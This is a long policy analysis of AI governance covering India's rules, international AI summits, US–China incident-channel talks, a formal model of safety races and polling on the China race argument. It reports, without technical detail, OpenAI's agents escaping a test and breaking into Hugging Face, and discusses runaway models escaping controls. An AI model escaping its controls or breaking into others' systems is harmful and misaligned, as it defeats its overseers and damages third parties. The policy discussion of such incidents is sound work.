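The February amendment is binding, but it deals with deepfakes and doesn't require anyone to test a frontier model. India therefore has no public, binding proposal on frontier models.

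US policy influenced this debate in the opposite direction from the race argument. Krishnan noted in July that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation and was now restricting access to some frontier models, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He took this as a sign that thinking on regulation had changed, though he still wanted rules that wouldn't stifle innovation. Vaishnaw hasn't said what changed his mind, and he was also worried about deepfakes and cyberattacks.

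### Restraint or leverage

The case for restraint is that India has almost no frontier developers to regulate and much more to gain from using AI. Yadav cites a report in which 41% of Indian workers used AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. A heavy rule, as the 2024 advisory would have been, could slow that use without making any frontier model safer, because the companies that train those models are in California or China.

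A shortage of Indian frontier developers is a reason to exempt Indian companies from regulation, but not foreign ones. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exclude both of Sarvam's new models and still cover the leading American ones. India could require developers of models above the threshold to share their test results, report serious incidents and give the safety institute access before launch. These requirements would not burden a start-up that builds a farming app, unless the foreign developer whose model it uses left India in response.

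How likely that is depends on how much the developer needs India. Yadav thinks that no global AI company can ignore a market with more than a billion internet users, and that this market gives India more bargaining power than its own frontier model would. He is probably right about the cost of building such a model, but he may overrate the market. India accounted for only 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. Indian companies also depend on these models, so banning one would hurt them too. India could realistically insist on incident reports and test results, which are a small burden for a developer, but it would have a harder time insisting on the right to approve each model.

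No Indian law could have kept Fable 5 running in June, since the US government, not Anthropic, gave the order. Using several suppliers helps only partly. Saket Dandotia, an Indian founder whose business lost access, said that diversification "buys time, but it does not buy independence". Open-weight models on Indian servers offer better protection, although they are usually weaker than closed models. Rules for foreign developers would serve a separate purpose, which is to help India learn what the models it imports can do.

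## Summits and US–China talks on AI safety

States that compete over AI have agreed to meet, to warn each other of accidents and to keep humans in charge of some weapons, but no two of them have agreed to limit the models they build. The declarations from four international summits since 2023 have shifted their focus from severe risks towards investment and access. The United States and China have also held direct talks, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though they haven't said publicly which incidents it would cover.

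### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who took part | What they signed | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | One declaration, signed by all | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A similar group, partly online | A leaders' declaration (10 countries and the EU), a ministers' statement (27 and the EU, without China) and commitments by 16 companies | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
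| Paris, February 2025 | About 100 countries | A statement by about 60 countries, including China but not the US or the UK | Investment, jobs and AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 countries | A declaration by 88 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | Access to AI and economic development |

The British government invited China to Bletchley although some Conservatives objected. China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group of governments without China. Those governments and the leading companies agreed that states should help test new models before release. China, the main rival of the United States, where most frontier models come from, was therefore not part of the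 summit's most practical agreement.

The Seoul summit came closest to a limit on development, though the promise came from companies. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and the UAE's G42, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Each company sets its own level, and nobody enforces the promise. It still gave outsiders something to check, and by the end of 2025 twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had published a safety policy.

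France used its AI Action Summit to attract investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission presented its plan for AI gigafactories. India's AI Impact Summit a year later was the first in a developing country. Its declaration concentrated on wider access to computing power, skills and AI services, and its initiatives were voluntary. Both the United States and China could sign it because it required almost nothing of them. The Trump administration endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

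Competition explains part of this change, since France and India both wanted data centres and companies of their own. But the guest list also grew from 28 countries to over 100. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developers, and their more immediate worries are about being unable to afford AI or use it in their own languages. Their governments would probably have wanted a broader agenda even if the United States and China had not been competing.

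### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

The Paris statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe and sustainable. It imposed no binding duties, so the US and UK can't have refused to sign it because of the cost of complying.

Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons in his speech. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He wanted the United States to remain the leader and other countries to build on American technology. He also warned governments against partnering with authoritarian states, which he said would use AI equipment to get into their partners' information systems. China, which sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the summit, signed.

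The British government had almost the opposite complaint. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security. The government denied that it was following Washington and noted that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Its criticism was reasonable, because the statement contained much less about dangerous capabilities than the Bletchley Declaration did. But Britain has signed plenty of vague declarations, including New Delhi's a year later, once the Americans were willing to sign too. The government probably refused to sign the Paris statement partly to avoid opposing the new US administration, though no minister has admitted it.

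### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to it. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, chiefly the chip controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

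The United States and China reached one agreement in 2024. In Lima on November 16, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise in 2022, but China had not. The statement set up no inspections, and compliance would be very hard to check because an inspector can't easily tell whether software in a command centre only advises an officer or can act alone. The two leaders could still agree because neither had anything to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

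### The September 2026 agreement

Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their second meeting, on September 24 and 25 in Washington, followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and leading developers had begun to talk about slowing down. At that meeting they jointly addressed, for the first time, warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Trump had written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed new guardrails.

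The US and Chinese governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Analysts told CBS and the Associated Press that there had been no major breakthrough but that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

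ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely but not exactly. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also announced that both sides would use Trump's term, super intelligence, yet the Chinese text calls the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These differences are harmless, but since the two governments have not agreed on a name for the technology, they may also need some time to agree on what counts as an incident.

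China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and US officials had already held their first dialogue on AI before the leaders announced it, during trade talks in the United States earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

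Putting AI in the trade talks has advantages because trade officials meet often and have the attention of both leaders. But if a quarrel over tariffs or soybeans stops the trade talks, it could stop the safety talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Either side might also offer cooperation on safety in return for concessions such as looser chip controls.

### Trump's rejection and the Shenzhen meeting

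Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on September 28 that China was ready to keep communicating with the United States through the dialogue, but also that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had already announced a round of talks in November.

Within a week of the summit, however, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). That same week, the US reached an agreement with China, and Trump announced the White House accord, in which six American companies promised to supervise themselves. He had already made the race argument in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and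 competition* (2026).

His two positions are compatible if he sees the channel as a way to manage crises and takes "working with China" to mean accepting rules for American companies. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described something in between in a speech on November 10. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. But the plan includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

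The presidents met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi again asked for AI to remain under human control. New American limits on Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect the same day.

The main result on AI came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is looser. Bessent didn't explain what makes an action major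 or how much a human must do, so an officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a few seconds might count as involved.

The Chinese account of Xi's remarks was more general. Xinhua's Russian-language service reported that Xi called on both countries to increase contact and coordination, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm the military promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship.

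It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November round. Reports from Shenzhen describe a meeting between the presidents, but not one between the officials who would have to work out the details. The known results are one exchange in September, an agreement in principle on a channel, and Bessent's account of the military promise. Neither government has published a list of incidents, a deadline for reporting them or a shared method for testing models.

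Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might start with something easy to build trust. Incident notification is the easiest AI subject for them to start with.

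### What incident notification would involve

The purpose of a warning is to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would find an intrusion from American servers, using methods as good as those of state hackers. They might reasonably blame the US government and retaliate, unless a warning had told them what had happened and which systems to check.

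As Berkowitz pointed out, the September announcements did not specify which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to report about them. The most detailed public discussion is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The article proposes that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report.

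A working procedure might look like this:

1. A company finds that its model has escaped its controls or entered someone else's systems, and tells its own government.
2. Officials check the incident against the agreed definition.
3. A designated office alerts its counterpart within a fixed number of hours, describing what happened, which systems are affected and whether the model is still active.
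4. The other government searches its own networks and asks questions.
5. Both keep a record, so that they can learn which kinds of failure are becoming more common.

The first step is weak in the United States because federal law doesn't require developers to report such an incident. California's usual 15-day deadline is too slow, and the reports go to a state office. China's 2023 rules exempt research, the stage when a new model is most likely to escape. A fast international channel therefore needs faster reporting at home, and the promise to China gives American officials a reason to require it that doesn't depend on who wins the AI race.

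Rival governments have agreed before to notify each other of dangerous accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They had an obvious definition of such an accident because radiation that crosses a border can be measured, but there is no equivalent definition for AI yet.

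A channel also helps only if governments use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government is most likely to stay silent when an incident is embarrassing or when it suspects the other side of lying, which is also when a warning would help most.

### Why limits on development are harder

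The table compares four kinds of agreement by what they cost a government that keeps its word.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What an honest side loses if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Some secrecy about failures | A warning it wouldn't have had anyway |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical knowledge | The knowledge it shared for nothing |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very little | Some safety, but the cheat loses it too |
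| Limits on training | Its lead, or its chance to catch up | Its position, perhaps permanently |

Notifying each other weakens neither country's position, because both can keep building models as fast as before. It also needs little verification. A government that receives a warning can check its own networks. If it receives none, it is no worse off than before the agreement, as long as it doesn't treat the lack of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

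There are two exceptions. A rival could learn how capable a model is from a report that it escaped its controls, so officials may be tempted to leave out the most useful details. A state could also attack deliberately and then use the channel to blame a runaway model. The other side would want logs and technical evidence before believing such a message, so the channel would require at least some verification.

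Limits on training would require much more verification. Suppose both countries banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in three months, so a country breaking the ban would need roughly 32,000 of them to finish a run in that time. With cooling, they would draw about 50 megawatts. A satellite could probably find a data centre of that size, but couldn't tell whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Counting chips would help only if inspectors knew how many there were to begin with, and smuggling makes that hard to establish.

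Efficient training makes inspection even harder, because an inspector might catch the largest training runs but miss a smaller one, such as DeepSeek V3's, that produced a nearly equal model. Some researchers propose building monitoring into the chips, but both countries would have to trust the designer. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, so it is unlikely to trust an American monitoring device.

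### Whether the two countries should go further

Supporters of an agreement argue that a model that escaped control or helped terrorists build a weapon could kill people in both countries, whoever trained it. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and his company asked governments to create secure channels for sharing information about threats. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could build trust with China first if Washington moved slowly. A state might manage to exchange research, but it can't negotiate limits on development or speak for the American military.

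The fear that a rival will not match one's restraint is also a reason for an agreement. Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September and warned in the same post that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". A company or country that slows down alone bears that risk. If both countries slow down, neither loses its position, and each gets more time to test its models. Amodei's warning is thus an argument against slowing down alone for long, but not against a limit that both countries can verify.

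Opponents doubt that such a limit is possible. Kreps herself thinks that the value both governments place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, calling a safety treaty fanciful because governments that understood the danger would also see that a lead of a few months might be decisive. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same.

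His argument is convincing if a few months can decide the outcome and nobody can detect cheating in time. It is weaker if a rival can catch up again, as Chinese developers have done repeatedly since 2025. An agreement that covered only the largest data centres would also be easier to check than a general ban, though it would leave out efficient models such as DeepSeek's. And a country has less to gain from cheating if the model it builds in secret might escape its control.

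Bessent prefers to rely on American strength, and told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead helps defenders find software flaws first, but it doesn't protect against accidents at American laboratories, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Doubts about China's motives appear in most of these arguments. China is behind in chips, so a pause would give it time to catch up, and its officials used the Geneva meeting to complain about export controls. Xi also gives up nothing by calling for human control while the White House refuses it. But a government can want an advantage and still fear accidents, and China's own safety framework warned of losing control of AI well before Trump and Xi discussed it. The suspicion is mutual, as the Global Times showed when it attacked Anthropic's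 call for slower development.

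## Does racing weaken safety rules? Models and evidence

In theory, a close race between hostile rivals makes the leader take fewer precautions, and a strict rule that binds only the leader can let its rival win. There is less evidence about how fear of a rival affects actual rules. Warnings about China may lower public support for limits on AI, but American voters still tend to favour those limits. Companies and members of Congress often make the race argument, though it's hard to tell how often the argument changes a vote.

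### A model of a safety race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of the problem at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
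- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

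Suppose every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of its closest follower by an amount Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s, where s is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it has to make up for its lower capability by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It gets 1 if its own AI works, so it can then expect about s − Δ. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

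(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ / e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower would overtake, because it could expect a payoff of almost 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.3 by staying behind. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 would let the leader raise its safety level to 0.8.

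### Information, enmity and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
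|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, which is why the paper suggests merging projects. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a team that knows it is just behind the leader can work out exactly how much safety to give up to win.

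This is awkward for governments that test models and share the results, because the tests also show who is ahead. But the paper notes that rivals that hide everything will find it hard to build the trust they need for an agreement. The model also covers only information about capability, so it gives no reason to avoid warning a rival about a dangerous fault.

### Adding a safety rule

The 2013 model has no regulator, but it's easy to add one to the two-team example. Suppose a law requires a safety level of at least 0.6.

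- If the law binds both teams, the follower can't go below 0.6, so it can't overtake unless the leader goes above 0.8. The leader can therefore raise its own level to almost 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%.
- If the law binds only the leader, the follower overtakes with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster stays at about 60%, but now the follower wins, and the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

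A law that bound only the leader and required a level of 0.4 or less would change nothing, because the leader already takes that much care. So in this model the race argument is right about a strict rule for one side, but wrong about a mild rule or one that binds both sides. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 partly bind both sides, since they apply to Chinese developers that offer large enough models in those jurisdictions, but they don't cover a model that a Chinese company uses only in China.

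*To Regulate or Not* (2020), a later model by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, simulates a population of developers who either take precautions or skip them to go faster, and who copy whoever does well. Developers who skip precautions risk setbacks, and punishment if someone notices. When the prize is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and regulation helps if the danger is large enough to outweigh the benefits of speed. When the prize is far away, developers can be more cautious than is good for society, and a strict rule would do harm. The same rule could therefore help or do harm depending on how near the most powerful AI is, and governments disagree about that.

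### How states differ from the teams

Both models assume that the first team to finish the race wins permanently. A country that can recover after coming second, as China has so far, has less reason to risk a disaster to come first.

States also don't set safety levels directly, as the teams in the 2013 model do, because companies train the AI systems. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so OpenAI would feel pressure from Anthropic and Google even if China had no AI industry. A government can reduce this domestic pressure by holding all its companies to the same rules, an option the model leaves out.

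In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But a language model in second place can also break into computer systems, and many people can misuse an open-weight model after its developer has lost the race.

The most important assumption for policy is that the leader in a race uses its advantage to be more careful. In the model, it does this because it knows the chance of disaster and wants to avoid it. A government that thinks the danger is small would not have that reason. President Trump cited the American lead over China when he postponed the first version of the review of new AI models, so a larger lead would not necessarily have made him more careful.

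### Voters and the mention of China

The clearest way to test whether the race argument sways voters would be to tell a random half of a sample about competition with China, then ask everyone about the same safety rule. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Older studies come close, but each falls short of this design in some way.

The largest reported change in opinion comes from *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), a poll of 2,000 registered voters by America's New Majority Project. Pollsters asked whether voters preferred policies that limit AI development or ones that let Americans develop it as fast as possible. They then told the same voters that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk and how far they trusted the party to keep an agreement. When the pollsters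 repeated the original question, support for limits had fallen from 66% to 50%, and support for the fastest possible development had risen from 19% to 33%.

The change was similar in both parties, at 12 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. It varied more by age. Support for fast development rose from 14% to 30% among the oldest voters, but only from 34% to 35% among the youngest.

These figures probably overstate the effect. The poll had no control group, so some people may have changed their answer because they were asked twice, and the questions in between presented only one side. The poll was also a joint project with Gingrich360, the company of the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, and America's New Majority Project advises readers that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions". Even after the one-sided questions, half the voters wanted limits.

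*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report from GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, found a much smaller effect in a randomized survey experiment with 2,000 Americans. Some participants read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The message about staying ahead had little effect on their answers. The warning about war, which included a quotation from Elon Musk, reduced agreement with more military AI investment by 27%. But the researchers told everyone, including the control group, that an arms race was beginning, so they couldn't measure the effect of mentioning the race itself. They also asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not about safety rules at home.

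In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed people in six countries, including the United States and China, between April and August 2024. They tested how support for regulation changed in response to arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government rules. Arguments about costs reduced support the most. The summary of their results doesn't give effect sizes or specify whether the costs included losing ground to a rival.

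Pollsters have also asked voters to choose directly. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter rules in April 2026 even if these might give China the lead. A March 2025 survey by the same firm had a similar result. Perhaps voters don't believe that the rules would make the country lose its lead, or perhaps they don't care much about keeping it. Some of the evidence fits the second explanation. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 43% of American adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI.

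Many Americans want both AI safety and American leadership in AI. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave monitoring of the most capable systems a 6 or higher, and 72% gave American leadership a 6 or higher. People who cared more about leadership were more likely to trust a multinational partnership to run such systems, but also more likely to say that no oversight was necessary.

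The pattern also appears outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for AI rules. The proposals varied at random in their aims, who would supervise companies, and whether the rules were national or international. Those that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to be statistically significant. It was also weaker among people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs. If politicians and officials resemble that group, they may find the race argument more persuasive than their voters do.

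Rivalry can also increase support for restrictions that fall on the rival. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans in a pilot experiment whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology. Support for encouraging an advanced technology averaged 3.5 if it was American and 2.6 if it came from a competitor, a large difference given the typical spread of 1.1 between people's answers. The sample is tiny, but the result fits a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, reported in TIME, in which 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

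### Legislators and lobbyists

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She found three ideas that industry witnesses kept repeating and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with national values and interests. She calls the third idea AI nationalism. William Dally of Nvidia, for example, asked senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead".

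Leach's category is broader than the race argument because it includes witnesses who praised small businesses or innovation without mentioning another country. She also chose representative statements instead of counting them, so her analysis shows who used the idea, but not how common it was or whether it changed a bill.

The tone in Congress seems to have changed between 2023 and 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) compares two Senate hearings held about two years apart. In May 2023 senators and witnesses called for broad regulation, but by mid-2025 the race with China had become the main concern about AI in Congress. R Street, a think tank that opposes much AI regulation, may welcome this change, and two hearings are a small sample. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar mood among politicians of both parties. It also quotes Sam Altman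 of OpenAI, who testified at both hearings, asking in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Laws are better evidence than speeches, and Congress placed few demands on developers even before the mood changed. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from annual defence bills, and they mainly prepared the government to use AI. This shows that Congress thinks of AI largely in terms of national security, but not that fear of China prevented safety rules, because the analysis leaves out failed bills and the reasons they failed.

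Politicians also use the race to argue for causes unrelated to safety rules. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said the United States was close to losing the AI race because China was building coal-fired power plants. Counting how often legislators mention China would therefore be a poor way to measure opposition to safety rules.

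The AI Now Institute argues that since the mid-2010s companies have cited an arms race with China to oppose regulation, including a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. These examples show that the argument is much older than the debate about frontier models, and that companies use it against rules with little connection to China. It is unclear from them how much the argument mattered, since bills fail for many reasons and the same companies also complained about costs. A stronger study would compare what each company told officials with the clauses that later changed. The shortened American review of new models comes closest to allowing this comparison, but even there the lobbying is hard to separate from the president's remarks about China.

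### The dispute over talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if there was no race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their paper to argue that a race, real or imagined, makes safety precautions and cooperation between researchers less likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar criticism of the idea that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence.

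In the 2013 model, such talk could lower safety by making the teams more hostile. If it raises the enmity between the two teams in the example from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.25, even though neither team's capability has changed. Telling the follower that it can easily catch up would have a similar effect if the follower believed it.

Some evidence suggests that perceived rivalry affects what governments build. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and found that the more sharply leaders felt the rivalry, the more their state invested in its capacity for AI. But Wang chose only countries that had built up this capacity, so the comparison can't show what a government does when it feels no rivalry. It also measures investment, and a government can spend more on AI without weakening a safety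 rule.

The AI Now Institute's main complaint is that the idea of a race brings American AI companies public money and protects them from regulation, because anyone who wants to hold them to account appears to be harming the country. It admits that the idea has also hurt the industry, since the same fear of China led to export controls that cost Nvidia and Oracle sales. Companies may profit from an argument, which is a reason to check it carefully, but that doesn't make it false.

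Defenders of the race argument say it matters which country leads. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", according to Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. The R Street Institute told Congress that European rules and state laws were constraining American developers and undermining efforts to stay ahead of China.

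Clark's point is about political values, which are a good reason to care who leads but don't imply that China would be more careless about accidents. American government tests did find much weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models in 2025. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by people who run a role-playing exercise about powerful AI, reports that players portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, and companies as less responsible than either government. These portrayals reflect the players' expectations and are weak evidence of how China's government would behave.

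Defenders also say that a comfortable lead gives a country time to be careful. The 2013 model supports them, since the leader's safety level rises with its lead. But a country can get the same result by reducing enmity, and measures that increase the lead, such as chip controls, may also increase enmity. If a policy doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

### Are the two countries racing for the same thing?

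The race argument is strongest if both countries want to build the same decisive technology and the first to do so will stay ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, American policymakers came to believe that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

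China's published plans focus on using AI throughout the economy. *Regulate or Compete?*, a forum post about American policy, also concludes that China doesn't put AI leadership above everything else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still publish many of their best models, which fits poorly with the pursuit of permanent dominance.

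China wants to lead in AI. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to "occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Chinese companies try to match the best American models, and both countries want AI for their armed forces and cyber operations. But there is little public sign that the Chinese government is rushing to build superintelligence first.

### Do safety rules cost meaningful time?

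Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Judging by Kimi K3, the gap was close to four months in July 2026. The gap may widen again if the limits on renting chips delay China's next models.

A 30-day wait would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead and a quarter of a four-month one. A 90-day wait would use up three-quarters of a four-month lead, which is a serious setback. But the company would mostly lose sales, since it can keep working on its next model during the review.

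Rules that require paperwork take much less time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what developing a frontier model costs, and notes that only a few companies train such models, once or twice a year. He gives no measured costs, but a rough estimate supports him. If a company hired 20 people at $500,000 a year each to write safety plans and reports, it would spend $10 million a year, which is 2% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's main duties begin. The share would be far smaller for the largest developers. Annual audits and outside testing would add to the cost, and limits on how fast capabilities grow would slow development by design.

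Industry groups see greater harm from regulation. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, cites a survey of more than 1,000 small and medium-sized technology firms in which six in ten EU and UK firms reported delayed access to frontier models. Half of the European and British start-ups used AI, compared with nearly 65% of American ones. ACT thinks regulation is probably the main reason. But the figures combine the EU with the UK, which has no law on frontier models, so regulation of such models can't explain the whole difference. The firms also reported when they could use a model, not how long it took to develop.

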